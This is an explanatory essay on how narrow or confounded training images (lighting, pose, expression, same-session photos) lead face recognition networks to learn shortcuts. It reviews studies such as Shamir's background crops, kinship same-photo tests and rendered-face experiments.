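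When both features were 90 percent accurate at predicting the label, networks with a hidden layer relied more on the magnified one. With enough magnification, they relied on it even when it was less accurate. When the magnified feature was 85 percent accurate, the other was 90 percent accurate, and the magnification was 64, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed almost no bias toward the magnified feature.

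That last result seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed badly. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlapped, so the best linear rule compensates for the magnification by shrinking the weight. Puli and colleagues' classes were completely separable, so training favored the solution with the smallest weights, which depends on scale.

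A feature is also more available when it fills more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. A standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Side light changes nearly every pixel of a face crop, so by this measure it should be very available, although they didn't test it.

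One experiment tested expression using photos of celebrities. Researchers trained networks to predict the dataset's "attractive" label and varied how strongly smiling correlated with it. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on photos where the smile and the label agreed. It fell steeply where they conflicted, much more than it would have under the best possible rule. The task was not identification, but the result shows that a network can rely on a smile more than its predictive value justifies.

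In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made all the cues equally predictive. In one of their training sets, of simple shapes, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of the four was enough for a perfect score. They then tested the networks on images that mixed cues from different classes, to see which cue determined the answer. Three quite different types of network, each trained from ten random starts, relied on colour almost every time.

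Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of more than 33,000 face photos labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. In the training photos, the three attributes always varied together. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none dominated as colour had. The three attributes together didn't explain the networks' perfect accuracy on photos with the familiar combinations, and the researchers suspected another, unlabelled cue. It could be lighting or picture quality, but the experiment can't confirm this. Because the classes were groups of people, the results show which facial traits a network learns easily, but not how it would tell two individuals apart.

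To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to memorise each cue in the set of shapes. Colour took about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 could not memorise orientation. Many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. The team also took networks that already classified by shape, disturbed their weights and trained them again on the ambiguous pictures. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks switched to colour.

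They didn't measure a lighting cue, but the position of a lamp should take little computation to find. For Maya and Tom, subtracting the brightness of the right cheek from that of the left was enough. Telling two faces apart in any light takes much more computation. This comparison is an inference, and it depends on how simplicity is defined. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers have formalised simplicity in several ways, including by a feature's size and position in the image and by how quickly a network learns it.

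The training procedure also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a test in which a small network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch in the corner of every zero and a green patch on the others. The researchers then swapped the colours. A network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of updating weights using small batches of data, got 66.6 percent right. One trained with Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, got 86 percent right.

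But learning more features at once is not always better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns features at a more even pace, on images of digits with a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the dominant feature, which was the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Simplicity bias can therefore protect a network from a weak nuisance variable. For faces, this suggests that a slight difference in light between two people may do no harm, while a lamp that moves from one side to the other could become the main feature the network uses.

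### Whether the network still learns the face

After training, engineers discard the classifier and keep the embedding. If the network learned both the lighting and the face but gives too much weight to the lighting, a new final layer could recover the identity signal. This won't work if the lighting prevented the network from learning the face, because the embedding then contains no identity signal.

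*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network can learn a shortcut at the expense of the real signal. The signal is whether two features match, and neither feature alone predicts the label. The shortcut is a third feature that usually agrees with the label. SGD learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The shortcut then gives most examples a large margin, which shrinks the updates and suppresses the signal, much as 1 − p shrank in the two-cue example. Accuracy approaches 100 percent on the examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the signal if there were no shortcut.

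The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal but also keeps the shortcut, with a separate group of units for each. This resembles the middle rows of the table, where exceptions made the face count for more but the light kept its influence.

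*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared larger image networks trained on skewed data with ones trained on clean data, layer by layer. The early layers contributed to the problem mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the deep layers mostly by losing the proper feature. Face embeddings come from deep layers, so if face networks behave the same way, discarding the classifier will not recover the lost information. The balance between these effects varied with the dataset and the architecture, so each system would need to be tested for this loss.

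### Missing conditions and confounded conditions

A training set can be narrow in two ways. A condition may be missing for everyone, for example because nobody sat under a lamp on the right, or it may be confounded with identity, as in the two-cue example. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the two separately among the causes of failure, as attribute values absent from training and as spurious correlations. The loss rewards the network for using a condition only when it is confounded with identity, because only then does it help to identify anyone.

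A missing condition can still cause errors. Suppose the light came from the left in every training photo of both A and B, and u was always exactly 3. The rules 2z and 2z + 0.5(u − 3) then give identical scores on every training photo, so the loss does not favor either. If the lamp moves to the right and u drops to −3, the first rule's scores are unaffected, but the second rule's scores all fall by 3. This shifts both faces towards "B", so the second rule misnames A 69 percent of the time and B only 0.6 percent of the time. These errors come from a weight on u that training left unchanged, and a weight of the opposite sign would have made B the face misnamed more often. With confounded light, swapping the lamps makes the program call A "B" and B "A", an error that training itself produces and would produce again from any starting point.

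The table applies only to the confounded case, where an exception helps by showing a person in lighting that normally appears with someone else. When a condition is missing from everyone's images, it provides no false clue to identity, and the network needs examples that show how that condition changes a face.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that come from how the data was sampled from correlations that exist in the world. Anna's desk by the window is the first kind, since better sampling would have included photos of her elsewhere. A man who smiles in every photo, or a celebrity who keeps one hairstyle for years, is the second kind. Collecting more of their photos at random would mostly add more with the same smile or hairstyle, and the clue will keep working on new photos until the person's appearance changes.

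Confounding also arises by chance when a person has few photos. Three pictures from one evening share lighting, a camera and probably an expression. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied this with everyday objects. They trained one network on equal numbers of images per class and another on a set where some classes had far fewer, then compared maps of the image regions each network used. The maps were very similar for the common classes but diverged sharply for the rare ones, a difference they attribute to background and other incidental cues. The maps are an indirect measure, and a network trained on few examples could use the wrong regions for other reasons. Face collections are often similarly uneven, with hundreds of photos of some people and a few of others.

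Most of these experiments have two or three classes, whereas a face network learns to distinguish thousands of people, which limits how much a lighting shortcut can help. Suppose a set of 4,000 people used ten lighting arrangements, with 400 people per arrangement and each person photographed in only one. Recognising the arrangement would narrow the choice from 4,000 names to 400 and cut the cross-entropy loss from log 4,000 ≈ 8.3 to log 400 ≈ 6.0. To reduce the loss further, the network would still have to learn facial differences among people photographed in the same light. But it would never need those differences to separate people photographed in different light, because the lighting is enough to tell them apart. Nor would it have to match one person across different lights, because the set contains no such pairs of photos.

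## Experiments with narrow image sets

Some researchers have tested this problem by removing the face from each photo and checking whether a program can still identify the person. Others keep the face but leave certain poses or lighting conditions out of the training images, then see where the network fails.

### Naming people from a corner of the photo

In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, Shamir (2008) took six collections of face photos commonly used to compare face recognition programs. He cut a small rectangle from the same place in every photo of a collection, choosing a spot with no face or hair in it, and tested whether a program could identify the person from the rectangle alone.

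The program described each rectangle with 2,633 numbers covering its texture, edges and brightness. It weighted each number by a Fisher score, which works like Fisher's ratio in the Fisherfaces method. It then gave each new rectangle the name of its closest match in the training set. Shamir trained on 80 percent of each person's photos, tested on the rest, and averaged over 50 random splits.

| Collection | People | Photos of each | Rectangle's share of the picture | Guessing | Program |
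|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 10 | 4% | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 22 | 8% | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 11 | 18% | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 11 | 18% | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 20 | 11% | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 576 | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 5 | 2.5% | about 0.1% | 13.5% |

Two of these results have simple explanations. The ORL rectangle, 20 by 20 pixels in the bottom right corner, often included some clothing. The makers of the Essex collection gave each person a different background to test how well programs separate faces from backgrounds.

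The other results are more surprising. The JAFFE rectangles show only blank background. In Yale B, objects are visible behind the sitter, but they seem to be the same for everyone. Among the first ten people in colour FERET, a few of the corners differ visibly and others look alike. Yet the program identified the right person 61 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Shamir blames the way the photos were taken, since a computer can pick up slight changes in light, position or focus that people miss. He didn't determine which of these was responsible. For future collections, he advises taking each photo of a person on a different day, which suggests that the likely cause is taking them all in one session. A random split then puts the same lamp, exposure and camera position in both the training and test sets, so the program can score well by recognising the session.

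Cropping to the face would remove the corner but not fully solve this, because the lamp and exposure that made the corner recognizable also affected how the skin looked.

The experiment proves that a shortcut was available in these collections. It can't tell whether any particular face recognition program took it. Shamir proposed correcting published scores with a formula:

P = C − (B − 1/N)

Here C is a program's accuracy on the faces, B is the accuracy from the background, N is the number of people and P is the corrected accuracy. For a program that scores 98 percent on ORL, the formula gives 98 − (78.8 − 2.5) = 21.7 percent. This result is almost certainly too harsh, because the formula assumes that the program needed the background for every photo that the background could have identified. The program may well recognise the same photos from the face.

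### Simple programs with high scores

Another way to check a test collection is to run a program on it that should fail. *Forward Engineering Object Recognition* (Pinto, 2011) used one that imitates only the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. The program passes each picture through 96 Gabor filters (16 directions at six widths) and feeds the results to a standard classifier. Nothing in it is designed to handle changes in pose or lighting. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) had already shown that such a program could beat leading systems at recognising objects.

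With eight training photos of each person, the program named everyone correctly on ORL. It scored above 99 percent on the 15 people in the Yale collection and above 98 percent on the 120 people in the AR collection. The same classifier scored above 98 percent on ORL even when given raw pixels. These results roughly matched or beat those of published face recognition methods.

Pinto then built a seemingly easier test with only two computer-generated faces, a man and a woman, on random backgrounds. Although the program had plenty of training images, its accuracy fell rapidly towards the 50 percent expected from guessing as the position, size and rotation of the faces varied more. So its success on the standard collections did not come from an ability to handle variation.

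A similar contrast appears with real photos from CVL, a collection covering 114 people. The program scored above 90 percent when it was trained and tested only on frontal views, but about 50 percent when the photos included heads turned to either side.

Unlike in Shamir's experiments, the program received the whole picture, including the face. It may therefore have matched real facial details between two nearly identical photos, which would not count as a shortcut. The high scores show that the collections contained little variation, but not which part of the picture the program used. The two-face test was also harsher than modern use in one respect, because current systems align the face first, which removes most differences in position and size.

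Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 uncontrolled photos of 5,749 people, was harder. The task is to decide whether two photos show the same person, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was 60 percent with raw pixels, 64 percent with the filters, and 68 percent with the filters and some other simple measurements. Early published systems had reached about 72 to 73 percent, so a very crude program achieved most of their advantage over guessing.

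In *How far can you get with a modern face recognition test set*, Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox (2009) combined many variants of the same simple features and set the weight of each through training. Pinto's thesis, which includes this work, reports that the combination matched the best systems of the time on LFW but still failed on the computer-generated faces.

A high score means more when a person's photos come from different occasions. NIST tests algorithms on pairs of mugshots of the same person taken 12 or more years apart, and the best algorithm rejects very few of them. Whatever older programs relied on, today's best ones can clearly recognise someone in good photographs taken in different sessions.

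### Relatives cropped from the same photograph

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a similar task, kinship verification, where a program decides from two face photos whether the people are closely related. Researchers often built image sets by cropping a parent and child from the same family photo and making unrelated pairs from different photos. Only the related pairs therefore shared the same lighting, colour tone, blur and camera noise.

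In *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) compared pairs of face images from two collections, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, by measuring the difference between their average colours, ignoring brightness. This method requires no training or knowledge of faces, but it performed about as well as the leading kinship programs. The researchers recommended against using either collection without a compelling reason.

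Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, tested the idea on five collections. They searched the web for group photos of people who were unlikely to be related, such as business meetings and sports teams, and found 24,827 usable ones. They used these to train a classifier to judge whether two faces came from the same photo. They then used its answers, unchanged, as guesses about kinship, counting "same photo" as "related". The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with that of published kinship programs and human volunteers.

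| Collection | Same-photo classifier | Median kinship program | Best kinship program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.8 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 67.2 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 87.2 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 | – |

The classifier beat the human volunteers on all four collections that have a human score, and it beat the median kinship program on two of the five. It also did better where more pairs came from the same photo, scoring 13 points higher on KinFaceW-II than on KinFaceW-I. It did worst on Families in the Wild, whose makers designed it with the same-photo problem in mind, according to *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020).

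Dawson and colleagues conclude that kinship programs probably rely mainly on the same-photo signal. That is plausible, particularly since other researchers found that these programs do better with colour pictures than with grey ones, but similar scores don't prove that two programs work the same way. Testing the kinship programs on relatives photographed separately would be a direct check. The best programs also scored well above the classifier. They may have learned something about family resemblance, or training on these collections may just have made them better at spotting shared photos.

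The design of the classifier matters for face identification too. Dawson and colleagues froze the weights of a network already trained to recognise faces and trained only the layers they added on top. These layers received 4,096 numbers per face from one of the frozen network's later layers. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, the classifier was wrong on only 7 percent of new pairs. Although the frozen network had learned to tell people apart, its output still contained plenty of information about the photograph.

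Some of that accuracy may come from recognising people who belong to the same group, as well as faces in the same lighting. Members of a school class or a football team tend to be alike in age, sex and clothing, whereas the comparison pairs came from randomly chosen photos.

### Leaving poses out of training

To find out what a network does with a narrow image set, researchers have to control the training images. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, did this with computer-generated faces. Their software uses 3D scans of real faces and can render an invented person from any angle under any light.

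The researchers created 30 artificial people and trained two network designs, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, to identify them. Each person's face varied only in how far the head was turned to the left or right and where the light came from. Each image appeared with 50 different background textures, so the background gave no clue to identity. The researchers left some conditions out of the training images and then tested the networks on the full range, where random guessing would be right 3.3 percent of the time.

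In the table below, 0° means a frontal view or frontal light, and the full range is −90° to 90°. Each restriction removes half of that range from training. The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows the lowest accuracy the network could have had on the missing half, assuming every error fell there.

| Training images show only | Network | Correct over the full range | Correct in the missing half, at least |
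|---|---|---|---|
| Heads turned −45° to 45° | AlexNet | 77.6% | 55% |
| | VGG-16 | 85.9% | 72% |
| Heads turned −90° to 0° | AlexNet | 81.8% | 64% |
| | VGG-16 | 86.9% | 74% |
| Light from −90° to 0° | AlexNet | 95.6% | 91% |
| | VGG-16 | 93.7% | 87% |

Both networks recognised faces in the poses they had trained on but failed much more often on poses missing from their training images. They still did far better than guessing, so what they had learned partly carried over to the new poses.

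Having few images of a pose was much less harmful than having none. In another test, the researchers gave AlexNet the same number of images either spread evenly over all poses or concentrated around the frontal view in a bell curve. It scored 99.98 percent with the even spread and 99.23 percent with the concentrated one. VGG-16 scored 99.44 and 98.97 percent.

Those averages hide a marked drop at the extreme poses. The test used 33 head positions, about 5.6 degrees apart, from one profile to the other. If all of AlexNet's errors fell on the two full profiles, it got about one in eight of those images wrong.

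It is slightly unclear how rare the extreme poses were, because Kortylewski and colleagues give the standard deviation of the bell curve as 7 without a unit. If they meant 7 degrees, the training set contained almost no heads turned more than 25 degrees, and a score of 99.23 percent is hard to reconcile with the 77.6 percent that AlexNet achieved after training on heads turned up to 45 degrees. A standard deviation of seven 5.6-degree steps, or about 39 degrees, would fit the results better.

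The networks also differed in how well they recognised faces at angles between those in the training images. When the training images showed heads at −45° and 45° only, AlexNet got 51.8 percent right over the full range of poses and VGG-16 got 70.5 percent. Adding frontal views raised the scores to 69.3 and 81.9 percent. After training on these three angles, VGG-16 recognised every face between −45° and 45°, while AlexNet still made errors at the angles in between.

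### Half the people from the left, half from the right

In each of those tests, the training set left out the same poses for every person. Kortylewski and colleagues then split the people into two groups of 15. The training images showed one group only between −90° and 0°, and the other only between 0° and 90°. Every pose now appeared in the training set, but no person appeared in all of them.

A network could in principle learn from the second group how a face changes as it turns to the right, and apply that to the first. But both networks did only slightly better on the missing poses than when no one in the training set had shown those poses. The researchers suspected that the networks had too much freedom and were memorising the images, so they penalised large weights as strongly as they could without preventing the networks from training. This slightly improved AlexNet's results but not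 VGG-16's. They concluded that these networks can't separate the effect of pose from identity unless each person's own photos cover the range of poses.

The split also confounds pose with identity, as the lamps did with A and B in the two-cue example. A head turned to the right always belonged to one of 15 people, so the network could learn to rule out the other 15. This alone should have made the scores worse than leaving the pose out for everyone, but they rose a little. Perhaps the networks learned something useful from the other group and the false clue cancelled most of the gain, or perhaps both effects were small. Counting how often the networks confused a person with someone from the other group, rather than their own, would help decide between these explanations.

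Fifteen people are also a very small sample for learning how faces in general look when they turn. Commercial training sets contain many thousands of people, most of them photographed from several angles, and Kortylewski and colleagues say that their findings have to be confirmed with larger datasets. They also tested the networks only on the 30 people in the training set.

### Why unseen light did so little harm

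The lighting result shows that a network can recognize faces under light it hasn't trained on. Both networks trained on faces lit from one side and correctly identified at least 87 percent of the faces lit from the other. AlexNet also did well when the heads turned through the full range of poses at the same time, even though none of its training images showed those poses under the new light.

Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on image gradients (the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next), because a new light direction alters gradients less than a new pose or a new person does. They also acknowledge that the software behind their images doesn't render hard shadows or the shadows that parts of a face cast on each other, such as a nose's shadow on a cheek.

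The way the software models light makes the task easier still. It uses the nine lighting patterns described earlier. If the face stays still and a lamp circles it at a fixed height, the brightness of any point on the skin then has to follow

brightness(φ) = c₀ + c₁ cos φ + c₂ sin φ + c₃ cos 2φ + c₄ sin 2φ

where φ is the lamp's position on the circle and the five c's depend on the colour and slope of the skin at that point. Five different lamp positions are enough to work out the five c's, and they can all be on the same side. Every image lit from the unseen side is therefore a weighted sum of images lit from the seen side, apart from rounding and clipped pixel values. This doesn't mean that the networks calculated such sums. It does mean that the unseen light was much less new than it looks to a human viewer.

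Real photographs don't follow this formula exactly, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 people from Multi-PIE, a collection with labelled poses and flash positions. They trained AlexNet on photographs lit from one side and tested it on those lit from the other, and it again did very well. Real flashes cast shadows, so the lack of shadows in the earlier test can't fully explain the network's success.

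The Multi-PIE test has its own weakness, because all the photos came from one session and each person had the same hair and clothes in the training and test images. The networks could have used any hair or collar left inside the crop to identify the person, whatever the lighting. The rendered images rule out the background as a clue, but they lack the shadows found in the Multi-PIE photos. Together, the two tests make a reasonable though not conclusive case that networks can cope with light from a new side. Kortylewski and colleagues call their work on real photos a proof of concept.

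The result also seems to clash with the findings of Adini and colleagues, whose filters often failed when the lamp moved. But their method compared one photo of a man with another through a fixed filter. AlexNet and VGG-16 trained on many images of each person under a range of lights, so the networks could learn which of that person's features stayed the same.

Most importantly, Kortylewski and colleagues split the people by pose but not by light. They restricted the light equally for everyone, so the unseen light was missing from the training data but not confounded with identity. We can therefore learn little from their results about a training set where Maya always sits to the right of the lamp and Tom to the left.

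### Whether one person's photos help with another's

Few training sets show every person in every condition, so it matters whether a network can learn the effects of lighting from some people and apply them to others. Belhumeur and colleagues left this question open for Fisherfaces in 1997. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) examines the question for neural networks and image categories in general, where a few categories often have many examples and most have few.

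The paper calls a change "class agnostic" if it affects every category in a similar way, and gives lighting as an example. A network that has learned from the large categories to ignore lighting should ideally ignore it in the small ones too. If it can't, even a large dataset may leave the network sensitive to lighting in every category with few images, such as the people with only two or three photos in a face collection. Engineers can sometimes make up for this by creating altered copies of the images, but the paper notes that this isn't feasible for some changes, such as a different background.

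Networks may well generalize across lighting more easily than across pose, despite the discouraging results of the split by pose. When a head turns, one part of the face disappears and another comes into view. A network that has never seen someone's right profile has to infer much of it from the frontal view or from the rough symmetry of faces. Moving a lamp leaves the same skin in view and changes its brightness by rules that are the same for everyone. Hard shadows weaken this argument, since they can hide part of a face almost as completely as turning the head does.

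*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, a later comparison of complete systems, fits this difference between pose and light. It tested five algorithms on six datasets and concluded that deep learning had mastered strong expressions and some types of illumination, while extreme poses and low-resolution images remained open problems. Because the algorithms differed in more than their training images, the comparison can't show how much of the progress on lighting came from more varied photos.

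## False rejections when conditions change

A simplified embedding shows how one weakness can make a system both reject the right person and accept the wrong one. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two parts, one for the person and one for the conditions in the photo:

embedding = √a · p + √b · c, with a + b = 1

Here p is a unit vector that represents the person, and c is a unit vector that represents the condition, such as light from the left. a and b are the shares of the embedding's squared length that come from identity and from the condition, respectively. Suppose also that the vectors for different people and different conditions are all at right angles to each other.

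Parts at right angles add nothing to the cosine similarity, so two photos score:

- 1 if they show the same person in the same condition
- a if they show the same person in different conditions
- b if they show different people in the same condition
- 0 if they show different people in different conditions

Training on confounded photos favours a large b. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.4 when the owner returns in new light and when a stranger appears in the same light as the enrolment image.

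| b | Owner in new light | Stranger in the enrolment light | Outcome at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | both correct |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | both accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both accepted |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | owner rejected, stranger accepted |

At b = 0.45, raising the threshold to 0.5 would fix the error. From b = 0.5 upwards, no threshold gets both cases right.

In real embeddings, relatives and look-alikes score well above zero, and conditions overlap. If two lighting directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, the owner in the last row scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and gets in. Small changes of light therefore do less harm than large ones. The identity share can also differ between photos. The owner's score in new light is then √(a₁a₂), which is 0.42 for a clear enrolment image with a share of 0.9 and a poor later photo with a share of 0.2. Two equally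 poor photos in different light would score only 0.2, so a good enrolment image can let the system accept some poor photos it would otherwise reject.

The model also doesn't account for information missing from the photo. If half the face is in darkness, the identity share shrinks, and something close to random may fill the rest of the embedding. Suppose the identity share is 0.3, the condition share is 0.1, and a random share of 0.6 differs from photo to photo. The owner in new light scores 0.3, as in the last row of the table, but the stranger now scores only 0.1. The false rejection looks the same in both cases, so only the stranger's score shows whether the network was matching the light.

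### Lighting

The best-known demonstration of how much conditions matter, now mostly of historical interest, is *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition Challenge Problem* (2011). In it, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues sorted photos of 437 people into three sets of pairs. All the photos were frontal and were taken with the same model of camera during one academic year, outdoors or in hallways, with whatever light was there. Each set had the same people and the same number of photos of each person, and the two photos in every genuine pair, meaning a pair showing the same person, were taken on different days.

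The researchers combined the scores of three leading algorithms from NIST's 2006 test. They also ran a simpler baseline, an improved version of Eigenfaces that evens out the shading by dividing each part of the face by a blurred copy of itself. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each system rejected at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Set | Leading algorithms, combined | Baseline |
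|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | 36% |
| Bad | 20% | 76% |
| Ugly | 85% | 93% |

The genuine scores fell, while the impostor scores hardly differed between the sets. Since the people are the same throughout, the gap can't come from some faces being harder to recognise than others. Ageing, a change of camera and a turned head can't explain it either.

The size of the gap is less informative than it looks, because it comes partly from how the researchers sorted the pairs. For each person, they put the pairs with the highest combined scores from the three algorithms in the Good set and those with the lowest in the Ugly set. The baseline, which was not used in the sorting, also performed much worse on the Ugly pairs, so the difficulty was not limited to those three algorithms. Lighting probably explains much of it, but expression, hair and focus could also differ between photos. Phillips and colleagues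 left the causes for later research.

They also cite a finding that how well a photo works depends on the other photo in the comparison. This also holds for the two-part embedding, because its genuine score depends on whether the two conditions agree.

*What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduces Eclipse, a more recent test set that varies brightness on purpose. Its photos come from MORPH, a large collection of frontal photos with neutral expressions, steady indoor light and a plain grey background. Half of the 6,000 pairs are genuine, each matching an over-exposed photo of a person with an under-exposed photo of the same person. The other half are impostor pairs, which show two different people in photos that are both over-exposed or both under-exposed.

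Fifteen networks, trained with five methods on each of three large web collections, judged between 81.3 and 84.0 percent of the Eclipse pairs correctly. The same networks scored about 99.8 percent on MORPH pairs chosen at random, so neither the camera nor the studio setting made Eclipse hard.

This result is difficult to translate into a rejection rate for two reasons. First, accuracy mixes false rejections with false acceptances, so at 82 percent accuracy the networks could have wrongly rejected anywhere from none to 36 percent of the genuine pairs. Second, Wu and colleagues used a face network to select the most difficult candidate pairs. The random pairs therefore differ from Eclipse in selection as well as exposure, although the researchers attribute the low scores to exposure. Testing the hardest pairs at normal exposure would show how much each factor contributes.

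Exposure is only one part of lighting. In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) distinguish the light that reflects off the skin from the camera's adjustments to exposure and contrast. People barely notice these adjustments, but they can cause serious problems for software. The woman unlocking her phone in bed faces both, since her lamp is dim and off to one side. Eclipse covers the brightness of the light but includes little about its direction.

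### Expression

Most photos in the popular face collections show a neutral face or a smile. In *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition*, Peña, Morales and colleagues ran a commercial expression classifier on nine collections. Neutral and happy faces made up 86 to 96 percent of each collection, and sad faces made up at most 0.4 percent.

They then tested three networks on photos from laboratory collections, where lighting, distance and pose hardly vary. VGG16 and ResNet-50 had been trained on the VGGFace2 collection, and the third, a larger network that used the ArcFace loss, had been trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The table shows how often each network ranked the right person first when it matched a neutral photo with one showing another expression. It also gives each expression's share of the training photos.

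| Expression | Share of VGGFace2 | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Share of MS-Celeb-1M | ArcFace network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.2% | 96.0% | 100% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Surprised | 3.3% | 89.4% | 100% | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| Disgusted | 2.0% | 50.3% | 94.4% | 4.6% | 99.3% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 77.3% | 97.1% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Sad | 0.2% | 90.3% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Fearful | 0.1% | 84.2% | 98.8% | about 0% | 100% |

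The ArcFace network almost always found the right person, but expression still affected its scores. Its genuine pairs averaged 0.51 between neutral and surprised faces and 0.65 between neutral and disgusted ones. These values behave like distances, since they are higher where identification is worse. Across the study, genuine scores varied by up to 40 percent with expression. As with the kiosk photos in NIST's tests, a person can rank first in a search and still fail to meet a fixed threshold. Peña and colleagues don't report rejection rates at a threshold, so their results don't show how often a change of expression would lock people out of their phones.

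They recommend reducing the expression bias in face collections, which may well help, but their figures don't show that the bias causes the weakness. VGGFace2 has ten times as many disgusted faces as sad ones, yet VGG16 did far worse on disgust than on sadness. It also did better on fear, the rarest expression, than on anger. The results seem to fit better with how much an expression distorts the face than with how rare it is, since disgust wrinkles the nose and narrows the eyes. The overall share of each expression also doesn't show whether the same people appear with several expressions.

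Expression had almost no effect on the impostor scores in these tests. If disgust moved every face's embedding in the same direction, two disgusted strangers should score higher than two strangers with different expressions. The study doesn't rule out such a shared shift, because it gives no separate figures for strangers with the same expression. But the result fits better with expressions moving each person's embedding differently, or hiding some of the identity signal.

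Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research in *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* for OFIQ, a German government project that develops open-source software to check the quality of face photos, mainly for border control. They conclude that leading systems cope with slight changes of expression but that more extreme differences between two photos can cause a false rejection. In one study they cite, people kept current systems from recognising them by grimacing. Another compared neutral faces with other expressions on open-source networks. It closely resembles the work of Peña and colleagues and may be the same study, so the review is only partly independent support.

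Some openly available systems still perform poorly when expressions vary. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) describes the accuracy of an ArcFace-based system as "quite low" on computer-generated faces with random expressions. The paper attributes this mainly to a shortage of large, high-quality public training sets, and notes that commercial models reach about 99.95 percent accuracy on databases of 12 million. The generator may also have slightly altered each face's identity along with its expression, which would make the task harder than with real people.

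### Pose, age and hair

Wu and colleagues ran their 15 networks on several other test sets, each designed around one difficulty. Random guessing would give the right answer half the time.

| Difficulty | Test set | Genuine pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | LFW | ordinary web photos | 99.7–99.8% |
| Pose | CFP-FP | one frontal view, one profile | 98.4–99.2% |
| Pose | CPLFW | two different poses | 93.0–95.1% |
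| Age | AgeDB-30 | photos 30 years apart | 97.6–98.4% |
| Age | CALFW | photos at different ages | 96.0–96.2% |
| Facial hair | Hadrian | clean-shaven, then a full beard | 90.2–95.7% |

Accuracy on the two pose sets differs by about five percentage points, so the choice of photos affects accuracy as much as the difficulty a set is supposed to measure. Some people in these test sets also appear in the training collections. The popular MS1MV2 collection includes everyone in AgeDB-30 and nearly everyone in CFP-FP. When Wu and colleagues retrained networks without these people, accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points or less on average, so the overlap barely affects the results.

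In NIST's tests on visa and border photos, when the heads in the two photos were turned at least 45 degrees apart, the best algorithm did only slightly worse, but the median algorithm rejected about five times as many pairs showing the same person.

Ageing differs from the other causes because it changes the face itself. Over 30 years, some of the features a network uses to identify a person change, even if both photos are perfect. Still, the best algorithms' results on NIST's mugshots showed that the effect is small in good photographs. Older programs had trouble over much shorter gaps. Gross and colleagues found that recognition consistently dropped when the photos were taken on different days, even with the same pose and lighting.

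Hadrian, also built from MORPH, gives the clearest evidence about beards. In its impostor pairs, both men have full beards. Wu and colleagues removed some pairs that were probably mislabelled, but unlike Eclipse, the set doesn't consist of the hardest candidates, so the contrast with the 99.8 percent accuracy on random MORPH pairs is easier to interpret. The error rose from about 0.2 percent to between 4 and 10 percent when the same man had a beard in only one of his photos and the strangers had matching beards.

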